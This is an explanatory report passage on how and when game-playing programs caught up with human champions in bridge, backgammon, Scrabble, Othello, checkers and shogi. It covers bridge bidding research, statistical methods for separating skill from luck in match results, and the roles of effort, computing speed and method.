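Here r is the pair's score on a deal, M is the number of bids the program made, and σ(b | s) is the probability it gave to bid b in situation s. The constant α keeps each step small. A good score makes every bid in that auction more likely, including any mistakes, and a bad score makes them all less likely. Over many deals, the mistakes tend to become less likely. This stage made the program about 2.3 IMPs per board stronger than the version that had only imitated experts.

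It scored +0.25 IMPs per board against WBridge5, but the researchers had to run the test by hand, so they used only 64 boards. With a standard deviation of 5.5 IMPs per board, the standard error is 5.5/√64, or about 0.7, so the result shows almost nothing about which program was better.

### Why self-play can get stuck

Gong, Jiang and Tian reported in 2019 that a program trained entirely by self-play had beaten WBridge5 by 0.41 IMPs per board, again over 64 boards. Self-play had worked well in backgammon and shogi, but those games have a guarantee that a game with partners lacks.

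In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, both players are playing optimally if neither can do better by changing strategy alone. Neither strategy will then lose on average to any opponent. A program can therefore improve one side at a time, and it can stop if neither side can improve any further.

Partners can reach such a point without being anywhere near optimal. Suppose two partners can each use one of two bidding codes:

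| | Partner uses code 1 | Partner uses code 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Player uses code 1** | 1 point | 0 points |
| **Player uses code 2** | 0 points | 2 points |

If both players use code 1, neither can gain by switching alone, although they would double their score by switching together. A learning method that changes one player at a time will therefore keep them on code 1.

This happens in practice even in very simple games. In one that Tian and colleagues tested, a player sees a number from 0 to 7 and sends three yes-or-no signals to a partner, who has to guess the number. Ordinary binary code solves it perfectly. Counterfactual regret minimization, a standard method for games with hidden information, averaged 89% because the pair would agree on signals for some numbers and leave the other combinations unused. With seven signals and 128 numbers, a neural network trained by self-play was right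 2% of the time. *Learning in Games with Progressive Hiding* (2024) describes another small cooperative game with an obvious solution, which a version of the standard method failed to find in any of 1,000 attempts.

Tian and colleagues' remedy, joint policy search, tests changes to both partners' choices together. In a small share of training auctions, the program tries combinations of a bid and the partner's next bid. It samples what the opponent in between might do, plays out each combination and adds the best to its training data. In the signaling game, the method found a perfect code every time.

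In bridge, a program trained by ordinary self-play beat WBridge5 by 0.29 IMPs per board, and a version with joint search beat it by 0.63. Each test used 1,000 boards and had a standard error of about 0.22, so luck could explain the difference between the two scores. Matches against ten separately trained self-play programs provide better evidence. The best version with joint search beat them by an average of 0.66 IMPs per board, compared with 0.27 for a version that was trained for longer instead.

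### Private codes

A pair that finds a good code for itself may end up with one that nobody else understands. Tian and colleagues looked at the hands on which one of their best programs made each opening bid and compared them with Standard American Yellow Card, a simple system popular with casual partnerships:

| Opening | Standard meaning | Program's meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1♥ | 12 or more points, at least five hearts | 4–16 points, four to six hearts |
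| 2♣ | 22 or more points | 6–13 points, at least five clubs |
| 2♥ | 5–11 points, at least six hearts | 8–15 points, at least five hearts |

Suppose the program opens 2♣ with 9 points and its human partner has 11. The human takes the bid to show at least 22 points and so counts at least 33 between them, normally enough to bid for twelve tricks. They actually have 20, half the points in the deck.

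The same code gives the program an unfair advantage over opponents who don't know it. WBridge5 interprets bids according to human conventions, so it may misread a 2♣ opening. Lockhart and colleagues point out that gaining points this way would be illegal in real bridge, although they too left the disclosure rules out of their tests. A table of opening bids discloses part of the code, but opponents can ask about later bids too. A neural network doesn't come with a list of what its bids mean, so somebody would have to work out a reliable explanation for each one.

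Lockhart's team at DeepMind tried to improve a human code without abandoning it. Their network first learned from a million deals that WBridge5 had bid using Standard American Yellow Card, and it learned to predict 94% of WBridge5's bids. It then simulated the rest of the auction for up to four plausible bids at a time and adjusted their probabilities:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp( V / (t√R) )

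V is a bid's total score over R simulated deals, and t controls how cautious the adjustment is. Suppose the network makes bid A 80% of the time and bid B 20%, and B scores 50 points more per deal over 30 deals. With t at 300, the exponent for B is higher by 1,500/(300 × √30), or 0.91, which multiplies B's odds by about 2.5 and raises its probability from 20% to 38%. GIB would have switched to B entirely. The network learned from the adjusted bids and repeated the process, so its bidding code changed gradually.

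They trained one version to play with an imitation of WBridge5 and another to play with itself, then tested both over 10,000 deals:

| Trained with | Gain as WBridge5's partner | Gain as a pair against WBridge5 |
|---|---|---|
| An imitation of WBridge5 | +0.48 | +0.56 |
| Itself | +0.12 | +0.85 |

Training with itself raised the program's score by 0.29 IMPs per deal when it partnered a copy of itself, but lowered it by 0.36 when it partnered WBridge5. So even two programs that started from the same human system came to rely on understandings that an outsider didn't share.

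One of the researchers, an expert player, also partnered both the new program and WBridge5 on 32 deals. The expert scored 0.97 IMPs per deal more with the new program, but the standard error was 0.76, so this is only weak evidence. The expert reported that the program stuck to the agreed system and differed from WBridge5 mainly in judgment.

Researchers have run into the same problem in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues (2025), in *A Generalist Hanabi Agent*, found that programs trained together struggle with unfamiliar partners. They built a program that could work with several others, even though those programs couldn't work with unfamiliar partners themselves.

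### How far the scores can be trusted

Kita and colleagues achieved the highest score against WBridge5 with one of the simplest methods. They trained a network on the same kind of recorded auctions that DeepMind had used, then had it play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself.

| Program | Learned from | IMPs per board | Standard error | Boards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rong and colleagues | Expert records, then self-play | +0.25 | Not given | 64 |
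| Gong, Jiang and Tian | Self-play | +0.41 | 0.27 | 64 |
| Tian and colleagues | Self-play with joint search | +0.63 | 0.22 | 1,000 |
| Lockhart and colleagues | WBridge5's auctions, then search | +0.85 | 0.05 | 10,000 |
| Kita and colleagues | WBridge5's auctions, then self-play | +1.24 | 0.19 | 1,000 |

The standard error of 0.27 over 64 boards looks too small. It implies that results varied by only about 2 IMPs per board, while the three larger tests imply 5 to 7. The last two scores are far beyond what luck could produce.

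Kita and colleagues tried hard to reproduce Gong's result, but they couldn't beat WBridge5 without the recorded auctions, even after doubling the length of training. This casts doubt on Gong's result. But Tian's program also learned without human records and won a 1,000-board match, so the failure may be due more to the details of the training than to any limit on self-play.

The +1.24 result against WBridge5 is not evidence of near-championship bidding, even though Tian and colleagues put the difference between a top professional team and an advanced amateur one at about 1.5 IMPs per board. WBridge5 is not a champion at human bridge, and the tests favored the learning programs by scoring each contract on its double-dummy result, which the networks had trained to maximize, while WBridge5 bids for real card play. This bias probably matters only a little. When Rong and colleagues checked their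 expert records, the double-dummy result was within one trick of the real one more than 90% of the time.

Undisclosed codes could matter more. Lockhart and colleagues separately examined deals on which one side never bid, where neither side could gain by confusing the other's bidding. Their program still gained 0.37 IMPs per deal, so part of its advantage was real, though these deals are also the simplest to bid. Kita and colleagues doubt that WBridge5 is still a good benchmark and have released their own program as an alternative.

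Tests involving language models have gone badly so far. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, language models wrote both the search method and the bidding advice for programs that then played WBridge5. Across all five series of runs, the programs won an average of 10% to 16% of the boards, and the best result was 37%. In the worst series, the advice rewarded bidding a suit no matter how high the auction had gone, so the program kept bidding up to contracts for all 13 tricks, failed to make them and lost more than 5,000 points per board. Nobody seems to have published a serious test of a language model doing the bidding itself against strong players.

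### Hard, or just neglected?

A contributor to the 2026 forum thought that AI could reach world class but that "there is just not enough financial interest". A good deal of evidence supports this. The ACBL, the American bridge league, lists programs from just seven countries at the 2019 computer championship, where Micro Bridge beat Synrey Bridge 120–35 in the final. The World Computer-Bridge Championship site credits a single developer each for Micro Bridge, WBridge5 and Q-Plus Bridge, three of the four semifinalists. Tian and colleagues' usual training run took about two days on two graphics processors. Fortune (2022) reported that Noam Brown called bridge unsolved and added that he wasn't working on it. *Set-Based Retrograde Analysis* (2025) reports that AI has made little progress in bridge for over 25 years, and that the best bidding and card play still rely on a search method Ginsberg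 published in 1996.

Stratego, a two-player board game with hidden pieces, is a useful comparison. In 2026 a program called Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, by 15 games to one with four draws. It had learned from 163 million games against itself, according to Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026). Actu Alt Plus' *Stratego, l'IA Ataraxos bat le champion pour 8 000 dollars* (2026) puts the cost of the computing at under $8,000. Hidden information alone therefore doesn't prevent a program from beating a champion, and doing so doesn't necessarily take a huge budget. But Stratego, unlike bridge, has no partners, so the guarantee for self-play still applies.

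Needing a partner makes bridge harder, but it can't explain the whole delay. A program wouldn't have to understand unfamiliar partners to beat a top pair, because two copies of it could play together as long as they disclosed their code. Starting from human auctions also avoids much of the difficulty of inventing a good code, and Lockhart's team had shown by 2020 that this works. Neglect is probably the larger part of the explanation, but the evidence for this is limited because no well-funded team is known to have tried full bridge and failed. A full bridge program would have to combine a strong bidder with a card player as good as NooK. It would also have to explain every bid to its opponents, which published bidding research has left out.

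## Telling skill from luck in match results

Most matches between programs and champions were too short to show who was better. One test is to calculate how often the program would do at least as well as it did if the two sides were equal. If each game is like a fair coin toss, nine games can turn out in 2^9, or 512, ways. The program wins exactly six games in 84 of them, seven in 36, eight in 9 and all nine in 1. It therefore wins at least six games in 130 of the 512 ways, or about 25%.

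| Match | Program's wins | Chance that an equal player does at least as well |
|---|---|---|
| Maven at a strong tournament, December 1986 | 8 of 10 | 5.5% |
| Logistello against Takeshi Murakami, 1997 | 6 of 6 | 1.6% |
| Maven against Joel Sherman and Matt Graham, March 1998 | 6 of 9 | 25% |
| Maven against Adam Logan, July 1998 | 9 of 14 | 21% |
| Quackle against David Boys, 2006 | 3 of 5 | 50% |

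The 25% is the chance of a score at least this good if Maven and its opponents were equal, not the chance that they were equal. Researchers usually want a figure below 5%, and only Logistello's result in Othello qualifies. Of the four Scrabble results, the closest is from 1986, when Maven faced a strong field rather than champions. Maven's two 1998 matches together give 15 wins in 23 games, which an equal player would match or beat 10.5% of the time. Including its two losses to Logan in 1997 raises the figure to 21%.

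### How far the dice can swing a backgammon match

A master beats a beginner in only about 75% of one-point backgammon matches, but in nearly all matches to 11 points or more, according to freerangestats.info's *Skill v luck in determining backgammon winners* (2016). Two masters are closer in skill, so luck matters much more between them. Across 317 matches on Backgammon Hub, luck affected the result more than accuracy did, even in matches to 13 points. A player one standard deviation better than the opponent wins about 54% of the time in backgammon, compared with 73% in chess and 83% in Go. Those percentages also depend on how much the players in each game differ in ability, so they don't measure luck alone.

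Gammons and the doubling cube make the swings larger in a series of games played for points. Müller (1999) asked in *statistics*, a newsgroup discussion, how far luck could push the score of a long session. Gary Wong replied that several hundred of his games had a variance of 8.4, which he rounded up to 9, giving a standard deviation of 3 points per game. Another player's rule of thumb implies about 2.4. Neither figure comes from a large study, but they are close enough for a rough calculation.

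The standard deviation of a total grows with the square root of the number of games. Over 100 games it is 3 × √100, or 30 points, so 95% of results between equal players fall within 59 points either way (1.96 × 30). TD-Gammon's eight-point loss to Malcolm Davis in 1998 is therefore compatible with a true difference from 0.67 points per game in Davis's favor to 0.51 in the program's. An equal player would lose by eight or more points about 40% of the time.

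Now suppose one player is better by 0.05 points per game. The expected lead after n games is 0.05n, and it reaches the edge of the 95% band when

0.05n = 1.96 × 3 × √n

which gives n = (1.96 × 3 / 0.05)², or about 13,800 games. The 1998 match took three days, so at that pace this would take more than a year of daily play. Even then, the better player would have only an even chance of a lead that large. Raising the chance to 80% takes about 28,000 games. With the smaller standard deviation of 2.4, the first figure falls to about 9,000, which is still far more than any champion would play.

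### Rollouts and error rates

The usual alternative is to grade the players' decisions. A rollout does this as follows:

1. Set up the position that results from each candidate move.
2. Have a program play each one to the end many times with fresh dice. A common number is 1,296, or 36 × 36, so that every combination of the first two rolls can occur once.
3. Average the results. The gap between the best move's average and that of the move actually played is the size of the error.

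If the best move averages +0.12 points and the player chooses one that averages +0.05, the error is 0.07. If the player makes nine other decisions without a mistake, the average error is 0.007 points per decision. Backgammon players multiply this by 500 to get a performance rating (PR), which here is 3.5. A lower PR is better. *Confidence intervals for PR* (Madsen, 2025) explains that forced and obvious moves don't count as decisions.

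A rollout doesn't need a perfect player. Tesauro reports that even Expert Backgammon, a commercial program that played below expert level, gave reliable rollouts for most ordinary moves, though less so for doubling decisions. A quick evaluation is riskier. In one seven-point match, the program Snowie rated a player's move 0.109 points worse than its own choice, but a rollout found the player's move better by 0.040. Grading by the quick evaluation alone would have heavily penalized the player for the better move.

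TD-Gammon looks stronger in rollouts of its games than in the match scores. Bill Robertie won their 40 games in 1993 by one point, but he lost 0.269 points per game to errors in moves and doubling, while TD-Gammon lost 0.176. In the 1998 match, the program's advantage in moving its pieces was about 0.13 points per game. A player with an advantage that size would still lose a 100-game match by eight or more points about one time in four.

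Error rates are noisy too, because some matches contain harder decisions than others. Madsen's PR was 5.26 over nearly 70,000 decisions, but he estimated from his own games that the 95% band for a single 17-point match, with about 230 decisions, is about ±2.5. Someone whose true PR is 5 could easily score 3 one day and 7 the next. For a stronger and more consistent player he knows, the band is ±1.6.

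### How accurate the best humans are

According to ANZBGF's *What is the BMAB?*, the Backgammon Masters Awarding Body, which grants international titles, requires a PR below 4.0 for a grandmaster. The program eXtreme Gammon grades the play. The Ultimate Backgammon Championship provides newer figures. In each seven-point match, it awards one point to the winner and another to the player with the lower error rate.

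| Player | Average error rate | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Masayuki Mochizuki | 2.11 | 2021 final |
| Thomas Kristensen | 2.34 | 2020 qualifying event |
| Sebastian Wilkinson | 2.61 | 2026 qualifying event |
| Hideaki Ueda | 2.61 | 2020 final |
| Zdenek Zizka | 2.72 | 2025 final |
| Thomas Myhr | 2.78 | 2025 final |

These figures come from Backgammon Galaxy's *UBC2026 Final*, which ranks players by their best tournament. They somewhat overstate the players' skill, since a player's best result probably includes some easy decisions. Zizka won the 2025 title by 14 points to 10, but he and Myhr were almost equally accurate. Each player makes roughly 1,150 decisions in twelve seven-point matches, so each rating is uncertain by about ±0.7, even if the players are as consistent as Madsen's strong acquaintance.

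A PR of 2.72 means losing 0.0054 points per decision. In Luigi Villa's match with BKG in 1979, the program had about 15 real decisions per game. At that rate a top human loses about 0.08 points per game, or perhaps twice as much once players have doubled the stakes. A perfect program would therefore need between 1,400 and 5,400 games to show by the score alone that it is better. At the top level, an advantage can't be much larger than 0.05 or 0.1 points per game.

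A player's error rate also doesn't exactly measure how well they do against people, because it is calculated as if both players continue perfectly. A player who makes a slightly inferior move to reach a position that the opponent will handle badly worsens their PR but may gain more from the opponent's mistakes. Zare (2000), in *Fundamental Equation of Luck and Skill*, applies the same reasoning to a player's own mistakes. Avoiding a difficult position is right only if it loses less than the mistakes the player would expect to make there.

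### Subtracting the luck of the dice

Fredrik Dahl, the programmer of JellyFish, introduced a way to keep the score but remove much of the luck from it. Montgomery (2000), in *Variance Reduction*, works through an endgame in which Blue wins at once by rolling a double, a one-in-six chance. Otherwise White rolls and wins three times out of four. Blue's chance of winning is

1/6 + 5/6 × 1/4 = 37.5%

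The method compares Blue's chances before and after each roll:

| Roll | Blue's chances before | Blue's chances after | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue rolls a double | 37.5% | 100% | +62.5 |
| Blue doesn't | 37.5% | 25% | −12.5 |
| White then fails to finish | 25% | 100% | +75 |
| White finishes | 25% | 0% | −25 |

Suppose Blue misses the double but White fails to finish. Blue wins, which counts as 100, and the total luck is −12.5 + 75 = +62.5. Subtracting the luck leaves 37.5. If White finishes instead, the result is 0 and the luck is −37.5, which again leaves 37.5. With perfect estimates of luck, one game is enough to find the true value of the position.

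Real programs' estimates are imperfect, and many players distrusted the method because it seemed to rely on the evaluations they wanted to check. Montgomery answers that bad estimates add noise but no bias, as long as the luck of all possible rolls averages zero. He tried exactly reversed estimates, which treated good rolls as bad ones. The average still moved toward 37.5%, though it took about four times as many games as with no adjustment. With the estimates that good programs make, he says, each adjusted game typically gives about as much information as 25 ordinary ones.

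Zare applied this to matches between different players, where the part of the result that luck doesn't explain is skill. In a one-point match between JellyFish and Snowie, he counted a win as +1 and a loss as −1. JellyFish won with total luck of +0.865, leaving an estimated skill advantage of +0.135. Grading the same match by errors with Snowie's strongest setting gave the opposite result, with JellyFish's mistakes put at 0.98 percentage points of winning chances and Snowie's at 0.17.

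Grading by errors counts the program's preferred moves as perfect, so players who choose the same moves score better. Human champions who train with the programs that later grade them have a similar advantage. Zare's adjustment avoids this bias by measuring the luck of each roll against the average outcome of all possible rolls. Suppose a program values a position at +0.2, but half of the rolls lead to positions it values at +1 and the other half to −1. If luck were measured from +0.2, it would be +0.8 or −1.2, which averages −0.2, so the player would seem unlucky in the long run. The adjustment instead measures luck from the average of the two outcomes, which is zero, so the luck is +1 or −1 and averages zero.

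The unbiased method is noisier. Zare thought that for this one match, Snowie's biased estimate was probably closer to the truth than +0.135. Over many games, the unbiased method should be more accurate. After an adjustment for luck, for example, GNU Backgammon and Snowie 4 came out level, although GNU Backgammon had won by 56 matches to 44 and had looked clearly stronger. The adjustment is now a standard feature, and *Overall rating*, a page of GNU Backgammon's manual, lists a luck-adjusted result beside the actual one.

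If each adjusted game counted as 25, the uncertainty over 100 games would shrink from ±59 points to about ±12, and about 550 games would be enough to detect an advantage of 0.05. That is probably too optimistic for matches involving people, whose level of play also varies from game to game. Zare's own example implies that each adjusted game counts as somewhat more than ten, which would still reduce the number needed to 1,400 or fewer.

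### Duplicate deals

Team matches in bridge remove some of the luck by using the same deals at two tables. Each team has one pair sitting North–South at one table and another pair sitting East–West at the other.

Suppose a team's North–South pair bids four hearts and makes it for 620 points. At the other table, the opposing North–South pair stops in three hearts with the same cards, wins the same ten tricks and scores 170. The first team gains the difference of 450 points, which the scoring table converts to 10 IMPs. A difference of 2,000 points would be worth only 19 IMPs.

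Close decisions still involve luck. Suppose one pair bids six spades, which makes only if a particular opponent holds the missing king, an even chance. The other pair stops in four spades. If the king is in the right place, the first pair scores 1,430 and the second 680. If it isn't, the first pair loses 100 and the second scores 650. The difference is 750 points either way, or 13 IMPs. The two bids were equally good, and which team gains the IMPs depends on a card that neither pair could see.

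Because of that sort of luck, results between equal teams still have a standard deviation of about 5.5 IMPs per deal. Detecting the gap of half an IMP per deal between an expert and the best players in the world takes (1.96 × 5.5 / 0.5)², or about 465 deals. GIB's match with Zia Mahmood and Michael Rosenberg lasted 14 deals. When the Dutch pairs beat Jack by 26 IMPs over 196 deals in 2005, the 95% margin of error was ±151 IMPs, so Jack could have been from 0.9 IMPs per deal worse than the pairs to 0.6 better.

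Giving both sides the same dice works less well in backgammon. Once the players choose different moves, a roll that wins the game on one board may be useless on the other.

### Points lost in Scrabble

Scrabble analysts can grade moves by simulation, much as backgammon players do with rollouts. If the best move leads to an average final advantage of 20 points and the player's move leads to 14, the player has lost 6 points. Adding up these losses for the July 1998 match gave the average losses of nine points per game for Maven and 40 for Logan.

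The difference in scores has a standard deviation of about 93 points per game, so the average over 14 games is uncertain by ±49 points, which is too much to show that 31-point gap. It would take about 35 games to distinguish a 31-point advantage from luck, and about 57 if only wins and losses counted, because a win by one point would then count the same as a win by 200.

The judge was again a program much like one of the players, but it still counted points against Maven for failing to exchange tiles. To erase Maven's advantage, more than three quarters of the points counted against Logan would have to be the judge's mistakes, which seems unlikely.

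### How much luck blurs the crossing dates

Luck blurs the crossing date more in backgammon than in Scrabble or bridge. Robertie put TD-Gammon 0.2 to 0.25 points per game behind the best players in 1991, and the 1998 error analysis put it about 0.13 ahead of Davis in moving its pieces, a gain of roughly 0.05 points per game per year. At that rate, the uncertainty in the 1998 score, ±0.59 points per game, equals about twelve years of progress in either direction, so the score is almost useless for dating the crossing. Adjusting the score for luck would narrow this to between two and four years. The rollouts suggest that TD-Gammon may have passed some of the best players by 1993, and 2002 is a cautious date for lasting superiority, so a range of about nine years is reasonable.

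In Scrabble, Maven won 15 of its 23 games in 1998, which is consistent with a true winning rate anywhere from about 46% to 85%. On those results alone, it might not yet have been better than the champions. The analysis of mistakes makes that unlikely, so the crossing probably came no later than 1998. Luck adds much more uncertainty about how early it came, because Maven's 1986 record is also consistent with a program that was already better than its opponents. The crossing could have come at any time between 1986 and 1998, though the later part of that period is more likely because Maven's simulations improved during the 1990s.

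Full bridge has no crossing date that luck could make uncertain. In declarer play, NooK won too decisively in 2022 for luck to matter. The crossing date there is uncertain because nobody staged a comparable test in the 24 years between GIB's expert performance in 1998 and NooK's win.

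## What set the pace: effort, computing power and method

Programs may have taken a long time to catch up with champions because computers were too slow, nobody had found the right method, or hardly anyone was working on the game. These causes are easier to tell apart in some of the six games than in others.

### How much work went into each program

Most of the programs that caught up with champions had a single author. According to *A History of Game-Playing Programs*, a set of lecture slides by the computer scientist Nathan Sturtevant, Chinook took ten people, five years and more than 200 computers, while Logistello took one person five years. The slides list eight years for TD-Gammon and 14 for Maven.

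The programmers' own accounts mostly agree with these figures. The Chinook team named five principal authors, so the figure of ten probably includes everyone who helped. The figure of 14 years for Maven is right only if counted from 1983, when Brian Sheppard began an earlier Scrabble program. He started Maven itself in 1986, 12 years before its matches with champions.

| Program | Game | People | Time | Person-years at most |
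|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iago | Othello | 1 | 5 months | 0.4 |
| Bonanza | Shogi | 1 | 2 years | 2 |
| Logistello | Othello | 1 | 5 years | 5 |
| TD-Gammon | Backgammon | 1 | 8 years | 8 |
| Maven | Scrabble | 1 | 12 years | 12 |
| Chinook, to 1994 | Checkers | 5 to 10 | 5 years | 25 to 50 |

The last column assumes full-time work, which overstates the effort for people who had other jobs. Paul Rosenbloom's figure for Iago, from *A World-Championship-Level Othello Program*, is the only one that measures working time, but it is the least useful because Iago was probably weaker than he thought. Logistello's five years are a better guide to what Othello required.

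Several people worked full time for eight years on Deep Blue, IBM's chess machine, designing their own chips and consulting grandmasters. According to *Frequently asked questions about the match*, Deep Blue examined over 200 million positions per second, while the Othello program Logistello examined 160,000 on an ordinary PC. The prize money was $1.1 million for the chess match and $4,000 for the Othello match. Yet Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by only one point over six games, while Logistello won all six of its games. Chess players had put far more work into their game than Othello players had, so a chess program had more to overcome. How long a program takes to cross the human range therefore depends partly on how much effort people have put into playing well.

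### The idle years in checkers

Arthur Samuel's checkers program beat Robert Nealey in 1962. Schaeffer and Lake (1996), in *Solving the Game of Checkers*, say that the win led people to regard the game as uninteresting, and that all the artificial intelligence research that might have used checkers moved to chess. Sturtevant quotes *Science News* in 1975, *Horizon* in 1978 and *Omni* in 1979, all treating checkers as a game computers had already mastered. Samuel never believed they had. He apologized in private letters for the trouble the misunderstanding had caused, and admitted he had no idea how to make his program good enough to play the world champion.

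Schaeffer and Lake probably overstate the effect of the Nealey game. Claude Shannon and Alan Turing had chosen chess by the early 1950s, and Allen Newell and Herbert Simon by 1958, so chess would have attracted most researchers anyway. The Duke team took up checkers in the 1970s despite its reputation as a solved game. But that reputation still made it hard for Schaeffer to get funding as late as 1992.

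Calendar years overstate the work that went into checkers. Samuel worked on his program from the early 1950s until at least 1967, and the Chinook team worked on its program for about seven years before it was clearly superior. If the Duke project lasted three years, people were seriously working on checkers for about 26 of the 45 years between 1951 and 1996. Even that count is too high, because Samuel worked only on and off.

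Without the gap, programs would probably have caught up sooner, but not by 19 years. Chinook came second to Marion Tinsley at the 1990 U.S. Open, a year after the project began. By 1996, two programs for home computers, Martin Bryant's Colossus and Gil Dodgen's Checkers, were among the top twenty players in the world. These results suggest that reaching master strength was fairly easy once people tried on computers of that period. Beating Tinsley was much harder, and Chinook's endgame tables would not have fitted on the disks available in the 1970s.

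### Shogi: a late start and an outsider

Takenobu Takizawa notes in *The Society Challenges the Japan Shogi Association* that work on shogi programs began in November 1974, 25 years after the first paper on computer chess. Programs took about 20 years to reach first dan, then gained roughly one amateur grade every two years. They beat the Meijin 20 years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Shogi is harder to search than chess, but its programmers made up five years of their late start, probably because they had faster computers and could borrow methods from chess.

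Hitoshi Matsubara, vice-chair of the computing society's project to challenge the professionals, thinks academic prestige partly explains the late start. In *How Will Artificial Intelligence Change the World?*, a 2015 lecture, he lists leading foreign researchers who worked on chess, including Turing, Shannon, John McCarthy and Norbert Wiener. Japan's leading researchers hardly worked on games, which made it hard for younger researchers to do so.

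Interest in computer shogi grew quickly in the 1990s, and its championship went from six entrants in 1990 to 22 in 1994 and 55 in 2001. *Computer Shogi 2000 through 2004* shows that most of the leading programs came from individuals or small groups. Jeff Rollason, for example, had quit his job at the University of London to work on shogi full time. He admitted that he lost every game to his own program, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Chips Stacked to Master Japanese Chess* (1999). A Go programmer interviewed for the same article did not consider games research a "smart career move".

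After 2001 the number of entrants fell to around 40, but shogi programs improved faster than before, so a growing number of competitors can't explain the faster progress. Kunihito Hoki's learning method and faster computers are better explanations. The competitors' association also encouraged programmers to publish their methods instead of keeping them secret.

Hoki was a postdoctoral chemist until May 2006, according to his career record. He recalls in his slides *Optimal Control of Game-Tree Search* that he came across papers on computer chess in the summer of 2004 and decided to write a shogi program. The following winter he borrowed optimal control theory from his work on controlling chemical reactions. The theory looks for the settings that steer a changing system toward a goal while minimizing some quantity, such as the fuel used to put a rocket on course. In Hoki's version, the system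 is a game developing move by move, the settings are the evaluation weights, and the quantity to minimize is the program's disagreement with professional moves. He released Bonanza in June 2005 and won the championship eleven months later. He said in a 2008 lecture, *Game Programming*, that he hardly knew how to play shogi.

Specialists had good reasons for not trying his approach. Most strong shogi programs used rules to discard many moves without examining them. *Game-Tree Search Algorithm Based on Realization Probability*, a paper shogi programmers wrote before Bonanza appeared, says that these rules took a great deal of tuning and expert knowledge, but that a program that considered every move could hardly compete with the best because shogi has too many moves. Bonanza did consider every move, although it used shortcuts from chess to abandon unpromising lines early. So a reasonable but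 mistaken belief was part of what held shogi programs back.

### What faster computers gained

Samuel's computer in 1963 could do 15 million additions a minute, or 250,000 a second. Chinook played its 1994 match on a machine with 16 processors running at 150 megahertz. If each processor could do one addition per cycle, that machine was about 9,600 times as fast.

If the number of positions doubles with each ply, faster computers should add about 13 plies to the search. The Chinook team gained at least two plies from a tenfold increase in computing power, which suggests a figure of about eight instead. Samuel's program of 1959 looked at least three plies ahead, and Chinook averaged at least 19. Faster computers therefore account for roughly half to four fifths of the difference in depth, and better search methods for the rest.

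Chinook also depended on storage. After a few moves, it was spending more time reading endgame tables from disk than calculating.

Extra computing speed adds less search depth in shogi. Hoki reports that each additional ply multiplied Bonanza's search time by about three in the opening and five in the endgame. A computer ten times as fast would therefore search about two plies deeper in the opening and one and a half in the endgame. Better search methods had already greatly reduced the work, since even perfectly ordered alpha-beta search multiplies it by about nine per ply when there are 80 legal moves.

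Rosenbloom thought computing power was not the main reason early Othello programs won. Programs on microcomputers took the top two places at the Northwestern tournament in 1980 and second through seventh at Santa Cruz in 1981. These results are weaker evidence for his view if most entrants used microcomputers, because microcomputers would then have taken most of the high places anyway. Iago, which won at Santa Cruz, ran on a university mainframe. It had finished fifth at Northwestern, and had since gained a new evaluation function but also a newer computer with twice the memory.

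### Changing one thing at a time

A few later comparisons separate the effects of better programs and faster computers more clearly. BILL, an Othello program from the 1980s, was still mediocre when Michael Buro ran it on a 1997 PC, so a faster computer alone did not bring the methods of that decade up to champion level. Logistello's new way of evaluating positions in 1997 improved its play about as much as a tenfold increase in speed would have. In shogi, Ponanza beat a top-division professional in 2014 while running at a tenth of the speed it had the year before.

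Programmers also tested the separate parts of Akara, the shogi program that beat Ichiyo Shimizu in 2010. Spreading the search over many computers raised its winning rate from 50% to at least 70%, a gain of about 150 Elo points. Bonanza gained about 240 points from its largest table of weights in a test between versions that searched to the same depth. The comparison is approximate because the two figures come from different programs and the larger table also takes time to use.

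In a similar example from chess, the program Deep Fritz beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik in 2006 while running on a personal computer. It examined 8 million positions per second, one twenty-fifth as many as Deep Blue, but it searched 17 to 18 plies ahead, while Deep Blue's basic search in 1997 reached about 13.

All these comparisons show that better methods mattered a lot once computers were reasonably fast. They don't show that the same methods would have worked on much slower computers. Running a modern program on a computer from the 1970s or 1980s would be the best test, but nobody seems to have done this for any of the six games.

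### Past forecasts

| Made in | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Checkers completely decidable within ten years | A proof in 2007 |
| 1984 | Bridge at the level of a strong club player by 1994 | The best programs were still slightly below an average club player |
| 1990 | By 2000, programs above the champion in checkers, Othello, Scrabble and backgammon, and at grandmaster level in bridge | Right for the first three, about right for backgammon, wrong for full bridge |
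| 1999 | A shogi program good enough to beat Yoshiharu Habu in ten years at the earliest, or never | A win over the Meijin in 2017 |
| 2001 | Champion-level shogi still a few decades away | The same win, 16 years later |

Levy made the 1984 forecast in *Creative Computing*, with the magazine's 20th anniversary as the deadline. He also predicted that a program would have beaten a chess grandmaster in a tournament by then, and one did so within about four years of the forecast. He was too cautious about chess and too optimistic about bridge, probably at least partly because chess had well-funded teams in those years while very few people worked on bridge.

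*Games solved* (Hsu, 2013) reproduces the 1990 predictions, which were the most accurate. Specialists made them looking only ten years ahead, at a time when strong programs already existed for most of the games. The shogi forecasts from 1999 and 2001 were too pessimistic. The forecasters could not have known that a chemist would soon find a way to set the weights automatically.

People also misjudged how strong programs already were. Sturtevant quotes a 1980 article reporting that a scientist named Bierman thought the Duke program was "knocking at the door" of the world checkers championship. The team accepted a $5,000 challenge match with Tinsley, then decided not to play. No program beat Tinsley in a game until 1992.

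Even the researchers doing the work could be far off in their estimates. In 1996 Schaeffer and Lake thought it might be possible in the near future to prove the result of checkers, but the proof took eleven more years. They estimated that about 10^18 positions could arise in sensible play. A proof needs to search only about the square root of that number in the best case, so they gave 10^9 as a possible minimum. The actual forward search examined about 10^14. The square-root estimate assumes that the program always tries the right move first and that one side can force a win. Checkers is a draw, so the team had to prove that each side could avoid losing.

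### Separating the causes

People started programming checkers, backgammon, Scrabble and Othello between 1951 and 1979, but programs in all four games overtook the best humans for good between 1996 and 2002. At a computer games event in 1997, Matthew Ginsberg told Science News (1997) that ten years earlier no program had been close to championship level in any of the games there. He overstated this for Scrabble, since Maven won eight of ten games at a strong tournament in 1986. Still, the four dates are surprisingly close together, and the obvious explanation is that computers became cheaper and faster. The Computer Olympiads, which began in 1989, also gave programmers a reason to compete. Four dates aren't enough to tell how much each factor contributed.

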